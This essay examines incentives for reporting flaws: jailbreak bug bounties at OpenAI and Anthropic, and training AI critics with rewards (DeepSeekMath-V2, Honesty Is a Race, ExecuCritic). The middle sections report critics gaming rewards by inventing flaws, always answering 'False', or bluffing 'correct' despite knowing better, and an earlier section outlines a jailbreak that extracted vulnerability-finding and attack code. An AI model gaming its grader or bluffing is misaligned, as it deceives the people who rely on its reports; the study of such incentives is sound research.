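The third column shows the best reason for the rule. If a person needs ten minutes to judge each try, the payer spends less than an hour confirming a fault that appears half the time, and almost ten hours confirming one that appears once in 20. It must spend the same time again after a repair, because a few clean tries don't show that a rare fault is gone. Without a threshold, anyone who had seen a model misbehave once could send in a report, and the payer would have the same sorting problem as curl.

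The developer runs the model and can often look up the original conversation in its own records, so it may not need to repeat the attack to confirm that it happened. Repeating the attack does show how often the fault occurs, which helps in setting the reward, but a low rate is a poor reason to refuse payment altogether.

How much a rare fault matters also depends on how many tries an attacker gets. If the developer blocks an attacker after three tries, the attacker has only a 14% chance of triggering a fault that appears once in 20 tries. Blocking works better against a user who keeps asking forbidden questions than against malicious text on a web page, because each victim's agent may read the page only once, so no single account looks suspicious.

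A sharp threshold also gives hunters a financial reason to strengthen a weak attack before reporting it, so OpenAI hears about it later. A hunter whose attack works 5% of the time gets nothing for it, but could earn up to $7,500 by making it ten times more reliable. Chance also matters near the threshold. If OpenAI tried an attack ten times and required five successes, an attack that really works half the time would fail the test 38% of the time.

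OpenAI's detailed terms are more flexible than the headline figure. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes them as accepting "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher proves that the result isn't a fluke. So OpenAI might pay for a fault that appears once in 20 tries if the harm were bad enough. But a hunter can't know in advance whether OpenAI will pay, and may not think the work worthwhile.

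The Forum post argues that 50% is far too high because a terrorist group would need only one successful attempt. This argument is stronger for jailbreaks than for hijacked agents, because a person seeking instructions for a weapon can ignore 19 refusals and use the twentieth answer. OpenAI applies the 50% figure to hijacked agents.

### Grading the harm

Anthropic has proposed a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which treats reliability as one consideration among several. Anthropic drafted it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It adds up scores for four things:

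- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to use, so that a method needing many tries scores low;
- how easily an attacker could learn of it.

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can raise the level but not lower it. It might raise it if the model revealed a serious, previously unknown security hole, even if the jailbreak was narrow or unreliable. A fault that appears once in 20 tries could therefore rank as severe. Anthropic hasn't tied the levels to payments.

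The first score depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find it before then would have scored high, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner can detect it, so the same behaviour would score zero overall. Even with an exact record of what a model wrote, a hunter cannot know whether it counts as a flaw without testing other models, including rivals' products.

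This question was central to a dispute in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on Fable 5 three days after its release. The controls also covered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

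Anthropic then tested the same requests on weaker models. Several of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including some from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak was minor and had unlocked only routine defensive work. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

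Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion because its newest models were off the market. But it based the conclusion on a comparison that others could repeat, and it reports that the government's testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Nobody disputed that the researchers had bypassed the safeguards. The government acted before there was agreement on how much that mattered, and a true report of a minor flaw kept two products off the market for more than two weeks.

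### The payer as judge

A developer has more to lose by admitting a flaw than by paying a $50,000 reward. Anthropic's safety policy allows it to release a model with dangerous capabilities only if its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level, so a confirmed universal jailbreak weakens the case for keeping that model on sale. The factories in Gujarat were in a similar position, but they had to pay an auditor to keep quiet, whereas a developer can narrow the scope of its bounty or grade a claim as minor.

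A developer also has good reasons to pay fair claims. If an attacker finds the same jailbreak first, the damage will be worse and more public, and a developer that becomes known for refusing fair claims will hear from fewer hunters. Anthropic's extra payments in 2025 suggest that these reasons can be enough to make a developer pay. But those payments came from a public contest with hundreds of witnesses, and the current programmes are private.

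There is little evidence on payments by OpenAI's public safety programme. The Forum post found that it had rewarded only six reports and that its average payment over the previous three months was $250, the minimum. (The post dates the programme from July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it.) The post considered it most likely that OpenAI's systems were already fairly robust, but also mentioned the possibilities that too few people knew about the programme or that OpenAI was interpreting its rules to avoid paying. OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or rejects, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

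According to the post, OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from the public programme because they are "complex and not addressable through traditional security fixes". This is a fair description, since a developer usually can't fix a jailbreak by repairing a line of code and has to retrain a classifier and accept more false alarms, as Anthropic did. But a bounty that covers only flaws with simple fixes will miss some of the most dangerous ones. The post says that Google also declines to reward jailbreaks, though it pays up to $20,000 for other flaws in its AI products.

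### Who may talk about a flaw

Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their private programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's covers the questions, the classifiers, the identities of other participants and jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed. Participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they are in it. OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and communication, so a participant who thought OpenAI had wrongly refused to pay couldn't publish the correspondence.

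The rules on publishing ordinary software flaws are much looser. Anthropic runs a separate software bounty on HackerOne, where it supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI aimed in 2024 to authorise publication within 90 days of a report. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws it finds in other companies' software 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic's reason is that another AI model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects users for less time.

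Different people may independently find the same jailbreak, too. Secrecy is still easier to defend for jailbreaks, because the answers they produce could help someone build a biological weapon, and a method that one developer has blocked might work on another's model. Neither reason justifies hiding how many claims a developer received, how many it accepted and what it paid.

Some hunters post jailbreaks online for fun, and for many, publicity is a large part of the reward, as it probably was at curl. Hunters who sign a non-disclosure agreement give up that publicity, so the bounty has to make up for it. Confidentiality also lowers the score on Anthropic's draft scale, which gives a method zero for how easily attackers could learn of it if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. That is reasonable for measuring danger, but basing payment on the score would penalise hunters for responsibly keeping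 their methods secret.

### Outside judges and shared reports

The Forum post recommends that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the amounts paid and the reasons, leaving out anything an attacker could use. It also recommends a much lower threshold for reproducibility and easier entry to the private programmes. Publishing the examples would take little effort and make it possible to check whether a developer applies its rules consistently.

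A further step would be to appoint an outside judge. A government testing body or an independent laboratory could hold the questions and the rubric and rule on disputed claims, with rewards coming from a common pool like the one that paid Gujarat's auditors. The judge would need expertise in biological weapons and permission to handle dangerous answers, which few organisations have. It might also want to keep the developers' goodwill, especially if it relied on them for access to models. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing. This lets outsiders see the flaws but not overrule Anthropic on a payment.

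Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks hunters who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models to report it to each company separately. Each company applies its own scope, evidence rules and confidentiality terms, so one may pay for a jailbreak that another refuses to consider. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for researchers who look for them, and shared infrastructure that would pass each report to everyone affected.

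Sharing reports of flaws among developers would make it harder for any one of them to bury a flaw. It would also bring back some of the rivalry that paying outsiders had removed. A developer could use reports of its competitors' weaknesses to win customers or alarm a regulator, and it would gain even if the flaws were minor. A grader the companies agreed on would need to rate each flaw's severity before the reports went to rivals.

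## AI critics rewarded for confirmed flaws

When a company misjudges a jailbreak report, one person may miss out on a prize. But an AI critic in training makes many thousands of claims, and if its grader accepts a certain kind of false claim, the critic learns to make more claims of that kind. DeepMind's debate critic earned its reward by persuading a judge to side against the proposer. Other developers have tried to reward critics only for flaws confirmed by a second AI model, an expert's notes or a test that runs the code.

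CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in 2024, was an early attempt to reward an AI critic for confirmed flaws. People planted bugs in computer code, and OpenAI trained the model to point them out. The trainers could therefore tell whether a critique had found the planted bug, but not whether its other claims were true. CriticGPT caught many bugs, but it also invented some and complained about trivial matters.

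### The right score for an invented reason

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a critic of mathematical proofs, called a verifier. The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems and had an AI model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal error.

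The critic reads a proof, describes any flaws and gives its own score. At first its reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the critic's score and s is the mathematicians'. This reward ignores the critic's reasons. A critic that scored a bad proof 0 and made up an error earned as much as one that found the real error. It could also score every proof 0.5 without reading any of them and never earn less than 0.5.

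Shao and colleagues therefore added a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks whether each flaw the critic names really exists. To train it, mathematicians rated a set of the critic's analyses. An analysis gets 0 if all its claimed flaws are unfounded and 0.5 if only some are. It also gets 0.5 if the flaws are real but don't justify the score, and otherwise it gets 1. The critic's reward became

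R = R_format × R_score × R_meta.

R_format is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 if it doesn't. R_score is the old reward, and R_meta is the second model's rating. The next table applies the formula to a proof with a fatal error, assuming the second model makes no mistakes.

| Critic's response to a fatally flawed proof | R_score | R_meta | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores it 1 and reports no flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 |
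| Scores it 0 and invents a flaw | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scores it 0.5 and names the fatal flaw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Scores it 0.5 and names a real but minor flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0 and names one real flaw and one invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Scores it 0 and names the fatal flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second model does not deter the critic from staying silent about flaws, because it is instructed to give full marks to any analysis that reports none, even if the proof has obvious errors. A critic that stays silent about a flawed proof loses its reward only because a mathematician has already scored the proof 0. The scheme therefore needs expert scores to deter silence, as well as the second model to deter the critic from inventing flaws.

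### Incentives that remain

The formula is lenient about small flaws. A critic that approves a proof deserving 0.5 still earns 0.5. Suppose the critic notices a possible minor error and thinks there is a chance q that it is real. On average, approving the proof earns 1 − q/2 and reporting the error earns q, so reporting earns more only if the critic is more than two-thirds sure.

The formula also rewards a critic for stopping after one flaw. A critic that has found a fatal error and is certain of it can collect the full reward by reporting only that error. If it adds another flaw that is 90% likely to be real, its average reward falls to 0.95. One fatal error is enough for a selector who only has to decide whether to reject the plan, but a proposer who wants to repair the plan needs to know all of its flaws.

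Inventing a flaw can still pay when the critic strongly suspects that a proof is wrong but can't find the error. Let q now be the chance that the proof is fatally flawed, and e the average rating the second model gives an invented flaw. Approval earns 1 − q on average, while a score of 0 with an invented flaw earns q × e. The invention is the better choice when

q > 1/(1 + e).

With no second model, e (the chance that an invented flaw is accepted) is effectively 1, and the critic gains by inventing a flaw if it is more than 50% suspicious. If the second model accepts one invented flaw in ten, the critic gains only if it is more than 91% suspicious. The check greatly reduces the incentive to invent flaws but removes it only if e is zero.

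### What the critic learned

After Shao and colleagues added the check, the average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs it hadn't trained on, and its scores stayed as accurate. But the second model, whose approval the critic was trained to win, also graded the analyses, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning what that model accepts, as DeepMind's proposer did with its judge.

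The finished system provides better evidence. DeepSeek used the critic to reward a model that writes proofs, and mathematicians then graded its proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human contestant scored 90. This suggests that a critic trained on known answers can stay useful on problems without an answer key, which DeepMind had not tested. But DeepSeek didn't also train a proof writer with the unchecked critic, so it is unclear how much the check contributed.

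The researchers also rewarded the proof writer for accurately criticising its own work. Previously, when asked to judge its proofs, it tended to call them correct even where the separate critic easily found errors. In the new scheme, the quality of the proof makes up 0.76 of the reward and the accuracy of the self-criticism makes up 0.24. A proof writer that produces a hopeless proof gets 0.24 if it correctly explains what is wrong and nothing if it claims the proof is right. Failing on purpose would not raise its reward, because a correct proof gets at least 0.76. Since it has no rival, admitting a flaw doesn't increase anyone else's reward.

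### Labelling proofs without mathematicians

As the proof writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, and mathematicians needed longer to score each proof. DeepSeek automated the scoring as follows:

1. The critic analyses each proof n times, independently.
2. If an analysis reports a flaw, the second model checks it m times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks support it.
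3. The proof receives the lowest score that any analysis gave it, if at least k valid analyses gave that score.
4. If no analysis has found a real flaw, the proof scores 1.
5. DeepSeek discards any other proof or sends it to a mathematician.

This procedure completely replaced the mathematicians in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues write that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but they give no figure for the agreement and don't publish n, m or k.

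The choice of k matters a lot. Suppose the critic analyses each proof 64 times. Each analysis of a flawed proof has a 10% chance of finding the flaw and getting it confirmed, while each analysis of a sound proof has a 2% chance of inventing a flaw that passes the check.

| Confirmed analyses required (k) | Flawed proofs labelled flawed | Sound proofs labelled flawed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.9% | 73% |
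| 3 | 96% | 14% |
| 5 | 78% | 1% |

A critic that usually misses a flaw can still find it almost every time if it analyzes the proof 64 times, but it also has 64 chances to make a false accusation. Requiring several confirmed analyses mostly solves this problem. The calculation assumes that the analyses are independent. If all 64 miss the same error because they come from the same model, the procedure labels the proof sound, and the critic then trains on that label.

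### When most of the examples are wrong

A critic rewarded only for its verdict can also do well by always giving the same verdict. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic of maths solutions and rewarded it when its final "True" or "False" was right. About 75% of the solutions in their data were wrong, and the critic soon learned to answer "False" almost every time.

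A critic could earn an average reward of 0.75 by giving that answer without reading the solutions. A critic that read carefully and judged 80% of them correctly would have earned only 0.05 more. When Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a critic that always gave the same answer averaged only 0.5, and the problem went away.

A developer can choose the share of flawed plans in training but not among the plans the critic later reviews. Suppose a critic finds evidence that is four times as likely to appear in a flawed plan as in a sound one. If half of all plans are flawed, a plan with that evidence has an 80% chance of being flawed. If one in 20 is flawed, the chance is only about 17%, and a critic that still assumed half were flawed would make many false accusations.

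Yang and colleagues also measured how often a right verdict comes with a bad reason. To prepare the critic for training, they showed a small model the correct solutions, asked it to write critiques, and kept only those that reached the right verdict. They then checked two samples of only 30 critiques each by hand and found that the explanations were accurate in 80% of one sample and 77% of the other.

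### Paying for the reasons as well

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares rewarding critics for verdicts with rewarding them for checked reasons. Mathematicians marked the errors in AI-written university-level proofs and separated fatal errors from ones that a small correction would fix. During training, another AI model compared the critic's analysis with the mathematicians' notes and set the reward. The researchers tested each version of the critic on 94 proofs it hadn't seen. Each of the last three versions in the table adds something to the version above it.

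| Version of the critic | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 76% | 52% |
| Rewarded for the verdict alone | 66% | 67% |
| Rewarded for the verdict and the reasons | 66% | 72% |
| With more annotated proofs, mostly flawed | 57% | 80% |
| With repaired proofs added | 81% | 77% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight readings out of eight accept it | 79% | 85% |

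Rewarding the critic's reasons helped it catch about five percentage points more of the flawed proofs without rejecting more sound ones. If half of the 94 proofs were flawed, as in the researchers' wider collection, the gain is about two proofs, so the evidence is thin.

The mix of examples had a larger effect. The researchers had asked the mathematicians to annotate the most difficult proofs, most of which contained errors, so the critic learned to reject too many sound proofs. They then had AI models repair the flawed proofs using the mathematicians' corrections. About 1,200 repaired proofs passed a check by stronger models and were added as examples of sound proofs. With those examples, the critic accepted 81% of sound proofs instead of 57%.

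Kong and colleagues also tested 11 existing models as critics, without special training. The average share of flawed proofs that the models rejected fell by about 12 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the reason was also right. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest setting, rejected 73% of the flawed proofs but gave an adequate reason for only 55%, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete explanation. It also rejected 95 sound proofs, 94 of them for trivial reasons, such as a missing step that mathematicians conventionally omit.

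### When bluffing beats finding the bug

For some kinds of work, a critic can prove that a flaw exists but can't prove that there isn't one. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this problem with short Python programs. Half of the programs were correct, and each of the others had one small change that made it faulty. The model could answer in two ways:

- It could call the program correct and earn 0.3, whether or not that was true.
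- It could call the program faulty and give a counterexample, meaning an input on which the program goes wrong. It earned r if the counterexample worked and nothing if it failed.

One program was supposed to return the nth term of a sequence that starts at a and grows by d each time. The correct version computes a + (n − 1) × d, and the faulty one uses n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, the correct version returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample, which a computer can confirm by running both versions.

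The researchers could have used tests to check a verdict of "correct", but they chose not to, so that every faulty program would represent one whose fault the tests miss. A model that calls a faulty program correct is bluffing, and it always receives a reward of 0.3.

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that work on faulty programs. An honest attempt then earns p × r on average, so bluffing pays more when

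p × r < 0.3.

The training method turns this difference into behaviour. It collects eight answers to each program and reinforces those that earn more than the group's average. If k answers out of n are bluffs, a bluff beats the average by

(n − k)/n × (0.3 − p × r)

and an honest attempt beats it by

k/n × (p × r − 0.3).

One of these is negative whenever the other is positive, so every group that contains both kinds of answer pushes the model in the same direction on average. This is the earlier rule for a critic under separation, with no penalty for false reports or for reporting itself. The 0.3 is the reward for not reporting a flaw.

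A critic usually doesn't know whether a program is faulty. If it thinks the chance of a fault is q, an accusation earns q × p × r on average, so it should accuse only when q is above 0.3/(p × r). Bottman and Oblomkov trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder and Phi-3.5-mini, with various bounties. The first column of the table shows p × r divided by 0.3, using p measured before this training.

| Honest pay ÷ pay for a bluff | Suspicion needed before accusing pays | Qwen: faulty programs called faulty | Qwen: correct programs called correct | Phi: faulty programs called faulty | Phi: correct programs called correct |
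| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.80 | Never pays | 0% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 0.95 | Never pays | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 80% | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2.00 | 50% | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.00 | 33% | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

Before training, 73.5% of Qwen's counterexamples worked, so the bounty had to exceed about 0.41 for honesty to earn more reward than dishonesty. At a bounty of 0.39, the model stopped reporting faults altogether within 20 training steps.

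### The effect of the correct programs

At a ratio of 1.25, honest reporting on a faulty program gets a higher reward than bluffing. Yet both models at first stopped reporting almost all faults, and they were still recovering when training ended. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the correct programs, where the verdict "correct" gets a reward of 0.3 and an accusation gets nothing. Training on those programs makes the model more likely to say "correct" on faulty programs too.

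They write the condition for honesty to rise at a given step as

p × r/b > 1 + κ,

where b is the sure payment, here 0.3. (In the exact version, p gives more weight to programs on which the model still wavers.) The term κ measures how strongly the correct programs pull the model towards "correct", relative to how strongly the faulty programs move its verdict. On code, 1 + κ starts at about 2.1. As the model settles on the right answer for correct programs, they stop pulling and κ shrinks towards zero. A run that starts between 1 and 2.1 therefore falls before it recovers, provided the model keeps making some honest attempts in the meantime.

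In one run at a ratio of 1.25, the researchers trained Qwen only on faulty programs. It kept reporting faults, but after 30 steps it called every correct program faulty.

The bottom row of the table shows that when the bounty was too large, at a ratio of 3, both models accused about half of the correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how far training on faulty programs changes a model's verdict on correct ones, and predicted that this problem would begin at a ratio of about 2.2. Simple arithmetic gives a similar threshold. Half the programs are faulty, so above a ratio of 2, a critic that can't tell the two kinds apart does best by accusing all of them. It loses only the 0.3 it could have earned for silence when an accusation is false. A penalty for failed counterexamples would mean a critic had to be more suspicious before an accusation was worthwhile, but the researchers didn't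 try one on code.

### Why confirmation is better than paying at random

The researchers also ran experiments on logic puzzles, in which the model had to decide whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. The model earned 0.6 for claiming without proof that the statement follows. It could earn the bounty by correctly saying that the statement doesn't follow and listing everything that does. A program checked the list.

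Some runs replaced the check with a lottery. Any claim that the statement doesn't follow earned the same bounty with a probability equal to the rate at which the untrained model's lists had passed the check. At the start of training, the two schemes therefore gave the same average reward.

At a ratio of 0.95, where bluffing earned slightly more reward than honesty, the model at first became less honest in all eight runs. In the four runs with a real check, it recovered and ended up giving the honest verdict on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where the statement didn't follow, compared with 1% or less in the four lottery runs. The real check rewarded only valid lists, so the model got better at producing them. Its success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which made honest reporting earn more than bluffing. The lottery rewarded careless and careful lists equally, and the model didn't improve.

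The paper's title refers to this race between honest attempts getting better and bluffs crowding them out. The ratio, calculated with p measured before training, predicted much of the outcome. In seven sets of experiments, including one on school maths where the safe option was to answer "I don't know", no run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time, while most runs with a ratio well below 1 did. Just below 1, the result depended partly on luck. Two runs at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps, but one ended at 76% honest and the other at 35%.

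These results suggest starting with a generous bounty and cutting it once the critic is good at proving its claims. In one test, the researchers trained the model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, then cut the ratio to 0.95. After that, the model gave the honest verdict at least 89% of the time. Models trained at 0.95 from the start dropped to between 6% and 48% before recovering.

If a critic can prove both kinds of verdict, the developer doesn't have to reward unproved ones. When this was tested on the logic puzzles, the models stayed at least 90% honest. Critics can rarely prove both kinds of verdict for ordinary code, so the developer has to give some reward for an unproved verdict or the critic will never approve anything.

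Models that had learned to bluff on the puzzles still had the information needed to answer honestly. Before training, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether a statement followed. After training, the same classifier still correctly ranked puzzles where the statement followed against puzzles where it didn't in 92% to 99% of comparisons, even in models that now gave the same answer to nearly every puzzle. DeepMind's critic could also tell right solutions from wrong ones when its reward depended on it.

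All the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code experiment ran only once. The same thresholds might not hold for large models or open-ended work.

### Reviewers who agreed on a flaw that did not exist

Asking several AI models to check a claim and going by the majority can still fail badly. Agarwal (2026) describes such a case in *Refute-or-Promote*. He used AI agents to look for security flaws in widely used software and had other agents try to disprove what they found. He didn't train or reward the agents for their reports, so a badly designed bounty can't have caused the mistake.

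The agents reported that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was open to a known type of attack. The attacker sends many altered copies of an encrypted message and watches how the software responds. If it responds differently when the decrypted contents happen to have the right format, the attacker can gradually work out the secret. Ten agents assigned to review the claim all confirmed it. (Agarwal also writes that more than 80 agents endorsed it, but his detailed account gives that as the number he deployed in the whole campaign.)

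Another agent then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The software responded identically in the two cases that should have differed. The reviewers had all assumed that a message with the right format contains the real key. That is true of the original message, but an altered message that happens to have the right format contains a wrong key. It then fails a later check, and from outside this failure looks the same as one caused by a wrong format.

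After this, Agarwal required a test wherever one was possible, but tests can be wrong. In work on another library, wolfSSL, a test appeared to confirm a leak but had detected its own calculation. DARPA's rule that a crash had to come from the software itself guards against this kind of mistake.

Reviewers also unanimously rejected a real flaw, a bug in the colour-management library lcms2, reasoning that an attacker would need to supply a file of at least 174 megabytes. Agarwal had asked a different agent to look for other ways of triggering the bug, and it found one that needed only 4.8 kilobytes. The flaw now has an entry in the CVE catalogue.

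One problem is that AI models make similar mistakes. Agarwal cites research finding that when two language models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, a share that grows as models become more capable. He had some success with a reviewer from a different developer's model family, which found errors in three of 19 repairs that the first family had approved. But he worked alone and changed his method as he went, so his figures don't show which of his precautions mattered.

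### Who checks the checker

These schemes all assume that confirming a named flaw is easier than finding one. This is reasonable because a flaw report tells the checker where to look. A mathematician told that step 14 divides by zero only has to examine step 14. Shao and colleagues report that AI models also learn to check claims more easily than to find flaws, but they present this as an observation from their own work and give no measurements.

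Kong and colleagues' results show how much a checker's performance depends on the information it has. Their checker, the open model gpt-oss-120b, agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time when it had the mathematicians' notes. When the same model judged proofs without notes, it rejected only 39% of the flawed ones. These figures don't directly compare checking with finding, because the notes gave the checker the answer as well as the place to look. DeepSeek's checker works without such notes, so the 96.7% figure isn't evidence of its accuracy.

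Whether a flaw is easier to check than to find depends on the kind of flaw. A counterexample to a program takes one run to check, however long the critic needed to find it. An objection that a step in a proof "doesn't follow" is harder to check, because the checker may have to prove the step to refute the objection. OpenSSL's reviewers examined a precise claim by reasoning about it and still got it wrong.

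Training makes the checker's errors matter more. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts 2% of the false claims that an untrained critic makes. By the earlier formula, a critic that can't find the error would gain from inventing one only if it were at least 98% sure that the proof was bad. But if the accepted claims have something in common, such as an appeal to an obscure theorem, the critic can learn to make only that kind of claim. The checker's error rate on the new claims then approaches 100%, and the critic needs to be only about 50% sure that the proof is bad, as if there were no checker. An error rate measured before training may therefore be far lower than the rate after it.

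One way to limit the damage is to give a critic influence only where its record is good. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, trained a code writer and a critic together. For each task the writer produces eight programs, the critic estimates how likely each is to work, and a computer runs the tests. The writer's learning signal for each program is

test signal + 0.5 × ρ × critic's signal,

where ρ measures how well the critic's ranking of the eight programs agrees with the test results. If they are unrelated, ρ is zero and the critic's opinion has no effect. If the critic ranks the programs backwards, ρ is negative and its opinion counts in reverse.

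On six programming benchmarks, the writer's average success rate was 48.3%, compared with 44.9% for a writer trained on tests alone. On repairs to real software projects, the system needed 10.7 test runs per solved task by the end, down from 18.6. But if all eight programs fail, the tests can't rank them, so there is no ranking to check the critic's judgments against. The method therefore can't be used to check the critic's reliability on the hardest tasks, where a good critic would be most useful.

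Using the same model in several roles creates another risk. DeepSeek trained its critic to do the checker's job as well, and built the proof writer from the same model. An error the model can't recognise may go undetected three times, when the model writes the proof, criticises it and labels it for the next round of training. As with the repeat readings in Gujarat, the developer can look for such errors by having mathematicians score a random sample of the proofs the system labelled sound.

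## Scoring rules for plans that may never be carried out

A checker can run a program or read a proof as soon as someone reports a flaw in it. Other flaws appear only when people carry out the plan. If a critic thinks that a new factory will open a year late, nobody can confirm this by looking at the schedule. The payer can ask the critic for a probability and pay according to what happens. But a convincing warning may lead the selector to drop the plan, and then no outcome will show whether the critic was right.

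### Paying for an honest probability

Suppose the critic states a probability p that the plan will fail. After the plan has run, the payer records the outcome as 1 for failure and 0 for success, and pays

1 − (outcome − p)².

A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the plan fails and 0.36 if it succeeds. If the true chance of failure is q, the average payment is

1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)².

The critic controls only the last term, which is zero when p equals q, so no other forecast earns more on average than its true probability. A payment formula with this property is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if every other forecast earns less. As Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a flat $5 payment is also proper but gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

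Many reasonable-looking formulas aren't proper scoring rules. One example is 1 − |outcome − p|, the form of DeepSeek's first reward for its proof critic. Under this formula, a critic who is 80% sure of failure earns 0.68 on average for reporting 80% and 0.80 for reporting 100%.

The quadratic rule also handles doubts better than a bounty with a charge for false reports. In the earlier arithmetic, a charge of 40 kept a critic who was 70% sure of a fatal flaw from reporting it, but under the quadratic rule that critic would report a probability of 0.7.

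### When the warning stops the plan

Now suppose the selector runs the plan with probability 1 − 0.9p, where p is the critic's reported chance of failure. A plan that the critic reports as certain to succeed always runs, and one reported as certain to fail runs one time in ten. The payer applies the quadratic rule if the plan runs and pays nothing if it doesn't. The true chance of failure is 0.8.

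| Critic's forecast | Chance that the plan runs | Average score if it runs | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.080 |
| 0.8 (honest) | 28% | 0.84 | 0.235 |
| 0.6 | 46% | 0.80 | 0.368 |
| 0.4 | 64% | 0.68 | 0.435 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 0.48 | 0.394 |
| 0 | 100% | 0.20 | 0.200 |

An honest critic earns 0.28 × 0.84 = 0.235, while a critic who forecasts 0.4 earns 0.64 × 0.68 = 0.435. The most profitable forecast is about 0.36. Even with no plan of its own and no bribe, the critic has a reason to play down the flaw, because it gets paid only if the selector goes ahead.

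Turning the payment into a penalty reverses the problem. If the payer charges the critic (outcome − p)² when the plan runs and nothing when it doesn't, an honest forecast costs the critic 0.045 on average and a forecast of certain failure costs 0.020. The critic now gains by exaggerating the risk of failure to make the plan less likely to run, which amounts to a smear. An intermediate scheme that pays 0.16 − (outcome − p)² when the plan runs would make honesty best, but 0.16 is q(1 − q), so the payer would already have to know q to set it.

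### Decision markets

Economists met this problem when they tried to use betting markets for advice. *Policy Markets* (Hanson, 1996) gives the example of one asset that pays $1 if Bill Clinton wins the presidency and a war follows, and another that pays $1 if he wins, war or no war. If the first trades at 6 cents and the second at 50, traders put the chance of war under Clinton at 12%. Swapping one for the other is a bet that is void if Clinton loses, since both assets are then worthless.

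In 1996, the Iowa Electronic Markets let people trade on the vote share each party would get under each possible Republican nominee. Berg and Rietz (2003) describe these markets in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* and argue that the party could have used the prices to judge Bob Dole before nominating him. Hanson's 1999 article "Decision Markets" turned the idea into a general method of choosing: open a market for each option, pick the option with the best forecast, and void the bets on the rest.

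Chen and colleagues show how this rewards a false accusation. In their example, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher chance of profit according to the market. The market's estimates are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast, using a quadratic rule.

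If the expert honestly lowers its forecast for solar to 1/3, the company chooses wind. The expert earns zero, because the solar bets are void and it has added nothing to the wind forecast. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, which is the worse investment. The expert then earns 2/9 on average for its accurate solar forecast, and nobody tests its lie about wind.

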